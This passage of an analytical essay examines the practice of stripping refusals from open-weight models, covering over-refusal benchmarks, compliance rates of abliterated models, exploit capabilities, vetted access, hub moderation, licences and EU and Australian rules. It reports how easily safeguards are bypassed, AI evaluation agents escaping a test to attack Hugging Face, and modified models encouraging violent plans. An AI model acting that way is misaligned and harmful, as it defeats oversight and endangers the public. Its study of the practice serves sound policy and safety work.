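No experiment appears to have tested whether warnings in these tutorials affect what readers do. Their effect probably depends on the reader. A mention of ethics won't deter a fraudster, and a determined one may not need the tutorial. But many developers at small firms would probably put the same harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning if a tutorial advised it and explained that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, just as they heed a warning about running out of storage. Hartford and Labonne instead give vague warnings about misuse that the people concerned will ignore, and leave out the accidents that a careful reader could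 prevent.

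## Do the factual claims behind the practice hold up?

People who defend removing refusals make four factual claims: that refusals often block legitimate work, that removing them has few downsides, that a modified model only answers questions, and that no milder method would help. Researchers have tested parts of each claim, mostly for other purposes.

### How often do models refuse legitimate requests?

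The most useful recent figures are a by-product of a persuasion experiment. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) first sent six commercial models 7,664 requests from ten public test collections. The collections' creators had labelled 5,914 of the requests harmless, although many of these look unsafe at first glance. Two other AI models judged each answer, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only when both agreed that it was.

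| Collection of harmless requests | Number of requests | Refusal rates, from the least to the most restrictive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 to 2.8 percent |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3 to 1.7 percent |
| PHTest (harmless part) | 2,027 | 1.5 to 5.7 percent |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2 to 11.9 percent |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 to 32.8 percent |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 to 45.2 percent |

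XSTest dates from 2023, when Hartford was writing, and current models answer nearly everything in it. They still refuse some harmless requests in the harder collections. Of all 5,914 harmless requests, Anthropic's Opus 5 refused about 5 percent and its smaller Haiku 4.5 about 20 percent, with the OpenAI and Google models in between. The same six models refused 60 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. That counts against the Masterclass's claim that refusal "fires on authorized work as often as on abuse".

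A model could score perfectly on XSTest and still refuse every penetration tester. Most of the test's harmless requests would be harmless whoever sent them, whereas a penetration tester asks for things that would be dangerous if an attacker got them.

The percentages also don't measure how often a model would refuse requests in ordinary work, because benchmark builders look for requests that are likely to cause trouble, which most people seldom send. The judging adds some error in both directions. When a human checked 100 responses, chosen mostly because they were hard to classify, the AI judges tended to label responses as refusals when the human considered them answers. But the refusal rates leave out partial answers, which may be useless to a professional.

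Opus 5's low rate is also misleading because it leaves out requests blocked by a separate Anthropic classifier, which can stop a request before the model finishes answering. The classifier blocked another 517 of the harmless requests, bringing the total turned away to about 14 percent. Editing a model's weights does not affect a filter like this, which runs on the company's servers. A user can avoid it by switching to an ordinary open-weight model, without removing that model's safety training.

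Nobody outside the companies could abliterate any of the six models, because their weights aren't public. The figures are for products that tutorial readers may be switching from, not the models they modify.

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that refusals can badly obstruct legitimate work, though the obstruction may have little to do with safety training in open models. OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped from a test and attacked the site. According to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), Hugging Face's investigators first sent their logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded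 actions in hours instead of the usual days, and running it locally kept the stolen credentials in-house.

The people doing this urgent work had every right to do it, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone had first removed GLM-5.2's refusals. Hugging Face now advises defenders to keep a vetted model ready on their own machines, which supports the case for open weights but not obviously for modified ones.

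GLM-5.2 may not have had many relevant refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and it refused none of them. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Other open-weight models are stricter, so a security team whose model keeps refusing could try a different one before editing the first.

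### What does removal cost?

Measured losses in performance range from negligible to serious. In the Masterclass, changes in mathematics scores range from a small gain to a loss of 18.8 percentage points. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that 0.6 percent of modified models' answers were errors and another 2.6 percent were nonsense, while unmodified models produced neither.

Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* concludes from the low error rate that people can remove refusals without giving up capability. That goes beyond the evidence. All 50 test requests were unsafe, and Sokhansanj checked whether the answers were coherent. Coherent answers can still be wrong, and he did not test whether the models could still write a working program or do arithmetic.

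Standard tests may also miss subtler changes. CTC Sentinel warns that abliterated models can behave quite differently from the originals, and cites a July 2026 study by Aleksander Fafuła on how abliteration affects models' decisions. This would matter most to someone who follows the Masterclass and gives a modified model control of tools, because a mathematics score won't show whether the model has become more reckless in general.

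The financial cost of removing refusals is low even for large models. CTC Sentinel reports that researchers have done it to Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. That is far more than the $5 Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it wouldn't deter a criminal gang or a small company.

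### Is a modified model only an answering machine?

Weidmann says that Heretic turns a model into "an answering machine". Sokhansanj ran the best-known test of how often modified models answer unsafe requests. On average, the 20 modified models complied with 80.0 percent of requests and the five unmodified models with 19.2 percent. He had an AI model draft the requests and revised them by hand. GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of the grades and agreed with 99.7 percent of them on whether the model had complied.

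The increase varied widely by type of request. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent for harmful instructions, a category that includes fraud, and rose least for requests for prejudiced content. Compliance also varied among the unmodified models, and one of DeepSeek's complied with 39 percent of the requests.

The averages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, more than a dozen of the requests concern Chinese regulations, some of which restrict political speech that is legal in most democracies. A model that stops refusing requests on those subjects has lost censorship in the ordinary sense, but its answers count towards the 80.0 percent just as help with fraud does. Second, Sokhansanj compared modified models from many families with only five originals, so some of the gap may come from differences between families.

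A gap of 60 percentage points is still too large for these problems to explain. Removing refusals works, though not completely. About 17 percent of the modified models' responses were not compliant answers, errors or nonsense, and most of these were presumably refusals.

The CTC Sentinel study, which Adam Hadley's organisation Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026, used harsher material. The organisation's staff graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message with no attempt at a jailbreak. Two of the models were modified versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. But the ordinary models weren't very strict either. Across all 27, only 57 percent of responses were full refusals, and in 15 percent the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content.

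On these figures, modification roughly doubles compliance, but in Sokhansanj's test it quadruples compliance. The ratio depends on which requests the testers choose and how strict the original models are, so neither figure should be treated as a constant. The terrorism study also tested only two modified models, which is too few to show how a typical one behaves.

Weidmann's phrase also implies that a modified model only gives answers. That was a fair description of most chatbots in 2023, but it doesn't fit a model that can use tools. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. It succeeded in 12 percent of its attempts against known browser flaws, which Vonk gives as 50 of 410. That was close to the result for Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 56 and which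 Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 managed 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 scored zero.

In another session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Weidmann could fairly say that Heretic adds nothing to this ability, which comes from Z.ai's training. But if a model can act for a day with little supervision, removing its refusals changes what it will do as well as what it will write.

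Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival model. The capability results are still credible because CAISI, in its own assessment, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Another Anthropic result weakens the case against the tutorials. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If the original model's safeguards are this easy to bypass, a criminal gains little from a modified copy beyond convenience. Removing refusals matters more when the original model is strict and capable, and a tutorial that works on any model does not distinguish between the two cases.

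### Do modified models encourage people?

Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism centre NCITE told NPR, in the report carried by WYSU, that he worries more about how some abliterated models egg users on than about the information they supply. If he is right, the claim that such a model "merely answers" is wrong, and counting its answers wouldn't show that. Hadley similarly argues in CTC Sentinel that a model that won't supply a recipe may still ease someone's doubts or treat a violent project as a serious one, and that small nudges add up over a long conversation.

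A plausible explanation for what Hunter saw is that developers train chat models to be friendly and supportive, and removing the refusals leaves that friendliness in place. The model may then respond to a bomb plot as warmly as it would to a harmless request, even if nobody trained it to approve of bombs.

However, Hunter was describing what he had seen, not reporting a measurement. No study appears to have counted how often modified models encourage dangerous plans, or compared them with the originals. The problem also isn't confined to modified models, since parents have accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. The terrorism study used only single questions and answers, which can't show whether encouragement builds up, so a fair test would need long conversations.

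### Why compliance isn't harm

A compliance rate measures only one of the steps between a request and harm. Suppose that *N* people ask a model for help with a crime. Let *c* be the share of them it answers, *u* the share of those answers that give workable help the person couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and *a* the share of people given such help who commit a crime they otherwise wouldn't have. The number of extra crimes is then *N* × *c* × *u* × *a*.

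Sokhansanj measured *c*. Raising it from 19.2 to 80.0 percent would quadruple the number of extra crimes only if the other factors stayed the same, and they might not. Any damage to the model's abilities would lower *u*. Easy downloads might attract people who wouldn't have bothered to jailbreak a commercial chatbot, which would raise *N*. If *u* is zero, there would be no extra crimes of this kind even if the model complied with every request.

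In Sokhansanj's results, some modified models with about 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as models five times larger. The larger models generally know more, so two models with the same compliance rate could differ greatly in how much they help a poisoner.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a clearer example. British and American government evaluators tested it in July 2026, and according to CTC Sentinel, its guardrails didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A test that measured only whether a model tries to develop exploits would have missed this difference.

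Tech Against Terrorism came closer to measuring *u*. For each request, its staff ran equivalent web searches to find what a competent person could in a similar time, then graded what the model added. About a third of the responses went further than the searches and helped materially with building a weapon or preparing a mass killing. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine gave technically accurate operational details.

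This is the best available evidence on Weidmann's comparison of AI with a search engine, and it counts against him. Many of the models did better than the search engine baseline "at least once", but that is a low bar because each model gave roughly 90 graded responses. The study also doesn't report separately how much the two modified models added, the figure that would matter most here. Graders assessed only the text, and someone who receives accurate instructions still has to get the materials, follow the steps and avoid being caught.

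Records of actual harm are limited. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate modified models from ordinary chatbots, and the use of a model in a plot doesn't prove that the plot would have failed without it.

For GLM-5.3, the evidence so far is reassuring but weak. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had criticised uncensored models in 2023, observed that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does weaken predictions of immediate disaster, but attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a developer has no record of how its model is used on a private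 computer. When Hugging Face first reported its own break-in, it couldn't tell which model was used in the attack.

### Vetted access

The Masterclass argues that a model can't distinguish a penetration tester from a burglar who types the same words. A company can tell them apart by checking who its customers are before giving them access. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this for their models that are best at building exploits, which organisations must register to use. Once a company knows its users, it can also relax the model's refusals. In June 2026, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive as well as more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

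Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues write that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This disproves the claim that defenders need modified models to do serious work. The result doesn't show how many applicants Anthropic turned away, how often the model still refused requests from accepted teams, or what the same teams could have found with an open-weight model.

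Access is the main weakness. Axios notes that advanced models like Mythos are often expensive and hard to access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai has made the same complaint, arguing that cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not only to those a few closed-model companies select. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software may need such a model as much as a bank does and have much less chance of getting through a corporate application process.

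As a compromise, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests, while aiming to allow authorised security testing. Then it published the weights, so anyone could get the model without applying. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that this loss of control is permanent. Vetting can therefore replace modified models only where the developer keeps the weights private.

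That is a problem for customers with confidential material. Hugging Face's investigators valued GLM-5.2 partly because the attacker's data never left their machines, and joining a vetted programme wouldn't have given them that. They would also have needed to join before the attack rather than apply during it. These programmes are for security work, so they don't help Hartford's novelist.

### Partial answers and better questions

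Another alternative is to train models to give the safe part of an answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale of refusal. At level two, a model hedges, holds back some details, or declines the exact request but offers a useful and safe alternative. At level five, it refuses even safe requests on neighbouring subjects, lectures the user or ends the conversation. These are very different experiences for a user, but an ordinary refusal rate doesn't distinguish between them. A developer could eliminate level-five refusals without changing the protection against dangerous requests.

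No study appears to have tested whether partial answers let professionals finish their work. Jordan's experiment offers indirect evidence from 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to produce something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had each request rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the model stopped refusing in 263 cases.

So current commercial models often refuse to produce the requested material but will discuss its subject. That should be enough for a student, journalist or manager who wants to understand a threat, but not for a penetration tester who needs working code or a writer who needs a villain's speech. The requests came from collections of harmless and controversial material, so the result also doesn't mean that a model would explain bomb-making to the curious reader whom Hartford defends.

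Users can also tell the model why they are asking. In the terrorism study, changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, with the technical content unchanged, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Most requests presented as research still failed, which is consistent with the Masterclass's prediction that models will often refuse even when students state their authorisation. But the stated purpose evidently affects the model's response, which is hard to reconcile with the course's description of refusal as keyword matching. A terrorist can claim to be a researcher just as easily, so developers who made models give such claims more weight would help both.

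Sokhansanj makes the more ambitious proposal of models whose values communities or individuals could adjust, so that people with a reasonable complaint wouldn't feel driven to a fully uncensored one. This would meet Hartford's objection that every model shares the values of one company, without giving up the refusals that nearly everybody wants. Sokhansanj offers it as a direction for research and doesn't test it.

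The claim that only removing safety training will meet users' needs is most convincing for people who need complete answers to dangerous questions, can't send their data to an outside company, and have found that ordinary open-weight models refuse them. A small security firm with confidential client records might meet all three conditions, as might a police unit that simulates attacks. Nobody appears to have counted these users or worked out their share of the people who download modified models.

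## What do model hubs, licences and laws say about modified models?

People can download modified models from Hugging Face instead of making their own, and the models' pages there look much like those of any other model. The uploader writes the description and chooses the tags, so "uncensored" and "abliterated" work mainly as search terms. A "Use this model" menu gives instructions for popular programs. Hugging Face generates these from the model's file format and software, regardless of whether the model refuses anything. If the uploader names the original model, the site lists the modified one among the original's "finetunes", beside versions adapted to write Portuguese or summarise contracts. Labonne's tutorial likewise recommends seeing abliteration as a form of fine-tuning.

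Hugging Face has a warning label, "not-for-all-audiences". Visitors to a page with this tag see a pop-up, which they can dismiss with a click or turn off permanently in their settings. The label is better suited to models that produce pornography than to models that could help someone write ransomware, because it only warns people about what they might see.

The site also lets users see the results of a scan for malicious code before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A clean result means the scan found no malicious code in the file, but the model may still write such code when asked.

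Such scans matter for people who download modified models. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports that a security researcher checked all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found only five malicious ones, but people had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them. The largest campaign used two models labelled "uncensored", each with a Windows program hidden in the file. One of the five was still available from Ollama, another popular source of models, when Faisal wrote on 28 November 2026.

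Ollama's pages are plainer than Hugging Face's, typically with a short description, a list of sizes and a single command that downloads and starts the model. Ollama's own library includes Llama 2 Uncensored, whose page credits the process described in Hartford's blog post. A user can download and run the model from that page without reading about anything it has lost.

### Forms and complaints

Uploaders on Hugging Face can require people to accept conditions before downloading a file. Meta does this for its Llama models, and at least one uploader of a modified GLM-5.3 does too. But anyone who has the original model can publish a modified copy without this step, so a version with no refusals may be easier to get than the original.

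Users notice such forms. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 662 Hugging Face discussions of 38 popular models by topic. Access and licensing made up 28.3 percent of the topics people raised about general language models, while bias and moderation made up 0.8 percent. The low share for bias and moderation doesn't prove users are indifferent to refusals, because the sample consists of mainstream models. The researchers also left out Perplexity's R1 1776 because political argument dominated its discussions.

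### What counts as "designed" for hacking?

Hugging Face's content policy bans some models. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, reproduces the relevant clauses in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. They forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

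A model without refusals doesn't clearly break either rule. The person who abliterated it may have wanted it to write better fiction, and its hacking ability came from the original developer's training. The second clause looks broader, since a modified model will often write malware on request. But if being able to generate malicious code were enough to break the rule, Hugging Face would also have to remove the original GLM-5.3, which can build exploits, and most good programming models.

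That leaves the uploader's purpose, and the main evidence of it is usually what the uploader wrote on the page. A rule that depends on this description is easy to evade, because an uploader can delete the word "hacking" and publish the same weights.

Hugging Face could also apply other clauses to modified models. One covers "content that harms individuals or groups", which is broad enough to include almost any dangerous model, though a file harms nobody until someone uses it. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes another, which lets the company moderate unlisted types of content as machine learning advances. Hugging Face therefore tolerates modified models by choice, since it could remove them without rewriting its policy.

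GitHub, where programmers share code, has a rule called *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. It forbids projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. GitHub considers how a project is configured as well as how its maker markets it, so renaming a project is a less reliable way to evade the rule. The rule doesn't cover hacking.

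### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that an account called Audnai had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found in November that the account still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which Audnai claimed refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other accounts were still advertising models for offensive hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types.

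Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others. The surviving Audnai models fit the theory that removal depends on marketing, since their names don't mention attacks. The ransomware model doesn't fit, because it stayed up even though its page said it was "built for offensive cybersecurity". The most likely explanation is probably that somebody reported one model and nobody at the company had looked for the rest.

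According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model also opens a public discussion, after the user picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description. A report about a rude comment goes to the company's staff instead. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains the company's preference for openness, saying that it encourages users and uploaders to settle conflicts together and intervenes "only when necessary". That may work when a model's card has the wrong licence. It is less promising when the uploader wants the model to write ransomware, and a user might reasonably hesitate to complain about that person in public.

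Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described tools for making sexual images of real people. The tools were still on the site even though they plainly broke the policy's rule on consent. A clearer rule about modified models would therefore change little unless the company also looked for violations.

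### Nvidia's unfinished purchase

Hugging Face, which makes these decisions, may soon belong to Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. The purchase isn't complete, although Stokel-Walker writes as if it were. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the deal still needed regulators' approval.

The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Under the proposal, Hugging Face would stay independent and wouldn't favour Nvidia's chips over its competitors'. These assurances about competition don't settle which models Hugging Face should host, and Nvidia, as a much larger company, would have more to lose from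 a scandal about one of them.

### What model cards leave out

The tags and the policy reveal little about a particular model, so a careful deployer has to rely on its model card. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for sentiment analysis (classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral). Four people checked each card against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template.

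The study found that 96 percent of the 500 model cards had nothing about bias, risks or limitations. About 15 percent disclosed the training data. More than half lacked key details of how the developers had trained the model, and about 88 percent of the developers overstated their model's performance.

These are small classifiers from 2024 that can't generate bomb-making instructions, so their makers may have seen little to warn about. Popular chat models could well have better cards. Kadasi and colleagues also found that models with fuller cards tended to be more popular, so the average download probably comes with a better card than the average model.

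Still, if the pattern holds for modified models, few deployers could apply the Masterclass's rule to use only models whose base and method they can trace. A card that omits a modified model's risks also wouldn't look suspicious, because so many ordinary cards omit them. Hugging Face could easily fix part of this by adding a required field where uploaders state whether they have deliberately reduced the model's refusals. Some people would lie, but most uploaders of modified models already advertise the modification.

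### Do licences survive modification?

A licence lets a model's original developer set terms for everyone who uses it, and some developers set few. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter and republish the model and doesn't list forbidden uses, so Perplexity didn't need permission to make its modified version, R1 1776.

Meta's Llama licences incorporate a use policy that forbids using the models for purposes such as creating malware and planning violence. The policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids deliberately removing safety measures, a ban that on a plain reading covers abliteration.

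On paper, licence terms still apply to modified models. People who publish a modified Llama model must include Meta's licence and begin the new model's name with "Llama". The Responsible AI Licence that the BigScience project wrote for its model BLOOM requires anyone who passes on a modified version to bind the next user to the same restrictions.

The uploader fills in the licence on a model's page and may get it wrong or leave it blank. A merged model can inherit conflicting terms from several parent models. Even if the licence is accurate, the developer still has to enforce it, and has little to gain from suing a hobbyist who uses a pseudonym.

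Restrictions on use work best on people who were unlikely to do much harm, because a fraudster won't be put off by breach of contract. They can affect deployers such as hospitals, but only if someone reads the licence. A hospital's lawyers may tell the engineers to find another model if they learn that a modified Llama breaks Meta's terms.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the person or company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the new version. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger that the most advanced models pose to society at large). The Commission's suggested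 indicator is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Removing safety training takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. According to the guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. When the same model is retrained, the number of parameters cancels out, so the fraction is roughly the new data divided by the old. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion to exceed one third. Someone who removed the refusals with 10 million tokens would use 1/500,000 of that amount. Direct editing involves no further training.

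Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took to train can use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) if the model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Both are enormous amounts for a hobbyist.

The Commission reasons that anyone who uses so much compute will probably change the model significantly. That is sensible, but an edit that costs a few dollars can also be significant, because it can remove most of a model's refusals.

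A regulator could try to close this gap with the Commission's own words. The one-third figure is only indicative, and a significant change in systemic risk is supposed to count. Removing a very capable model's refusals might well be such a change. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a narrower test, in which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. It presents this as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so neither document settles the question.

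Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model would have to document the changes and the new training data, though people who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation. These basic duties don't require a model to refuse anything. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the dangers. A hobbyist who shares a model for free might have none of these duties, since the Act's definition of supplying a model requires "a commercial activity", though a free release can count as one.

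The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly on the ground that original developers can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's risk. But developers can easily foresee abliteration, which people have carried out on many models since 2024. The Commission also says that a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, so a capable model falls in that category with or without its refusals. Together, these points suggest that the developer of such a model should plan for its safety training to be removed. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

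Hosting a model doesn't make a hub its provider. In the Commission's example, a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository remains the provider.

### Australia's rule for hosts

Australia puts duties on platforms that host models. According to its *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), eSafety may require a "Model Distribution Platform" to enforce policies that make users reduce certain risks, to provide ways to report models, and to disrupt attempts to share child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism.

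In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Before uploading a model, users must now take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate either kind of material, according to the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas labels this as a rule for Australian users, but eSafety says it applies to every account holder. If Hugging Face doesn't enforce the rule, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

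This clause covers modified chat models more naturally than the one about malicious code, because it concerns risk rather than purpose. The two modified models in Tech Against Terrorism's study rarely refused to help with terrorism, and someone who deliberately produced that result would struggle to claim they had minimised the risk. The argument is open to challenge, since advice to one would-be attacker may not count as material that promotes terrorism, and eSafety's announcement is mostly about sexual images. But it gives Hugging Face a reason to act regardless of what the uploader calls the model.

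Laws elsewhere tend to regulate how people use a tool. Transformer notes that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in both the United States and Britain, but that as of June 2026 neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools that make them. Britain had passed a ban that had not yet taken effect. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order told agencies to set up a review of advanced models before release, but CTC Sentinel describes that review as voluntary.

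### Should hosts stay neutral?

Hugging Face argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness spreads power and lets more people examine AI for possible harms, but admits that it means "less risk control". Hugging Face's own break-in in July 2026 supports this view, because its investigators had to turn to an open-weight model. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* concludes that what matters is who owns and controls the model. That is a strong reason for Hugging Face to host open-weight models, but a weaker reason to host modified ones.

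Uneven enforcement is a better argument for neutrality. If a host removes Xi's singing but keeps Biden's, it isn't obvious that it should decide which refusals are necessary. If Nvidia completes its purchase of the host, a subsidiary of one of the most powerful companies in AI will make those decisions, which is the concentration of power that Heretic's developer fears.

Removing models from one hub may also just move them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that after Civitai, another hub, banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. But only one of these two large hubs had banned the models. If both had, users would have had to find them somewhere more obscure, and fewer people would have come across them by chance.

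The experts whom Stokel-Walker interviewed disagree about how the benefits of unrestricted models compare with the risks. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of the story, 何 (2026) reports that Alan Woodward accepts that these models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi wants researchers to study how to customise a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle way between full developer control and almost no limits.

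A host could apply something like Arditi's idea by basing its rules on what a model can do. Hugging Face could reasonably leave alone a small model that answers everything, since it is useful to a novelist but not much use to a competent hacker. There is a stronger case for restricting GLM-5.3 without its refusals, because it is much more capable. The host wouldn't have to test every modified copy, because the ability comes from the original, and only a few originals are that capable. For copies of those models, it could require uploaders to identify themselves and downloaders to apply for access. Some security researchers would find this a nuisance, and determined criminals would get round it, but the host's treatment of a model would no longer depend more on the uploader's description than on the model's abilities.

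CTC Sentinel recommends duties at several points between the developer and the user, though it states that it does not oppose open weights. Developers would try to remove their own safeguards before a release and publish their findings. If removal proved easy and the model was very capable, they might release it only to selected users or not at all. Repositories would also have duties, as would inference providers, which run models for customers on rented machines.

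The proposal for inference providers is the most practical for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who wanted a modified version would have to rent the hardware or pay someone who had it. A provider could check who was running such a model at scale, even if the file was free to download. The proposal wouldn't help with smaller models that fit on a laptop, and CTC Sentinel itself warns that someone could offer a modified frontier model as a service from a country that doesn't object.

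## How do the tutorials and the modified models spread?

Labonne's abliteration tutorial had 364 upvotes (single clicks from account holders) on Hugging Face in November 2024, five months after it came out, and 918 in September 2026. It gained about 73 a month at first and about 25 a month after that, a steady rate for a technical tutorial whose example model, a relative of Llama 3, is long out of date.

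In late January 2025, Labonne's abliteration tutorial had 414 upvotes on Hugging Face, compared with 266 for his guide to fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and 39 for his article on how models choose their next word.

The tutorial's code is also part of Labonne's free course on language models, which is much better known than the article. In April 2026, the course had 77,900 stars (a kind of bookmark) and 9,000 forks (copies in other users' accounts) on GitHub, according to Star History's *mlabonne/llm-course*.

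Most people who starred Labonne's *mlabonne/llm-course* (2023) probably came for something other than abliteration, since the course covers language models in general and dates from a year before the article. A catalogue of training for researchers lists its subjects as artificial intelligence, large language models, machine learning and Python. The number of stars is therefore weak evidence of how many people have tried abliteration, but someone who takes the course to learn ordinary skills may come across refusal removal among them.

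### Translations and copies

A Korean version of the tutorial, *언어 모델의 검열 해제* (2024), appeared about five weeks after the original. It keeps Labonne's point that safety features help prevent misuse. It adds that Meta has done in-depth research on balancing safety with helpfulness and refers readers to the company's papers, so it explains slightly more fully why the refusals exist.

Another copy, prog.world's *GPT-4O machine translation of the article “Uncensor any LLM with abliteration”*, omits the opening paragraph, which contains one of Labonne's two warnings, and starts with the explanation of the method. The English text was probably translated from a Russian version, because it has "failure behavior" where Labonne writes "refusal behavior", and the Russian word *otkaz* can mean either "failure" or "refusal".

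Refusal removal now also appears in software manuals. Nous Research lists it as an optional skill in the user guide for its Hermes agent.

One reader commented on Hugging Face that Labonne's article "reminds me somehow of cracking of games". Most people who play a cracked game download a copy after somebody else has removed the copy protection, and modified models spread in much the same way. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published a modified model of their own, while *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tracked 43.1 million downloads.

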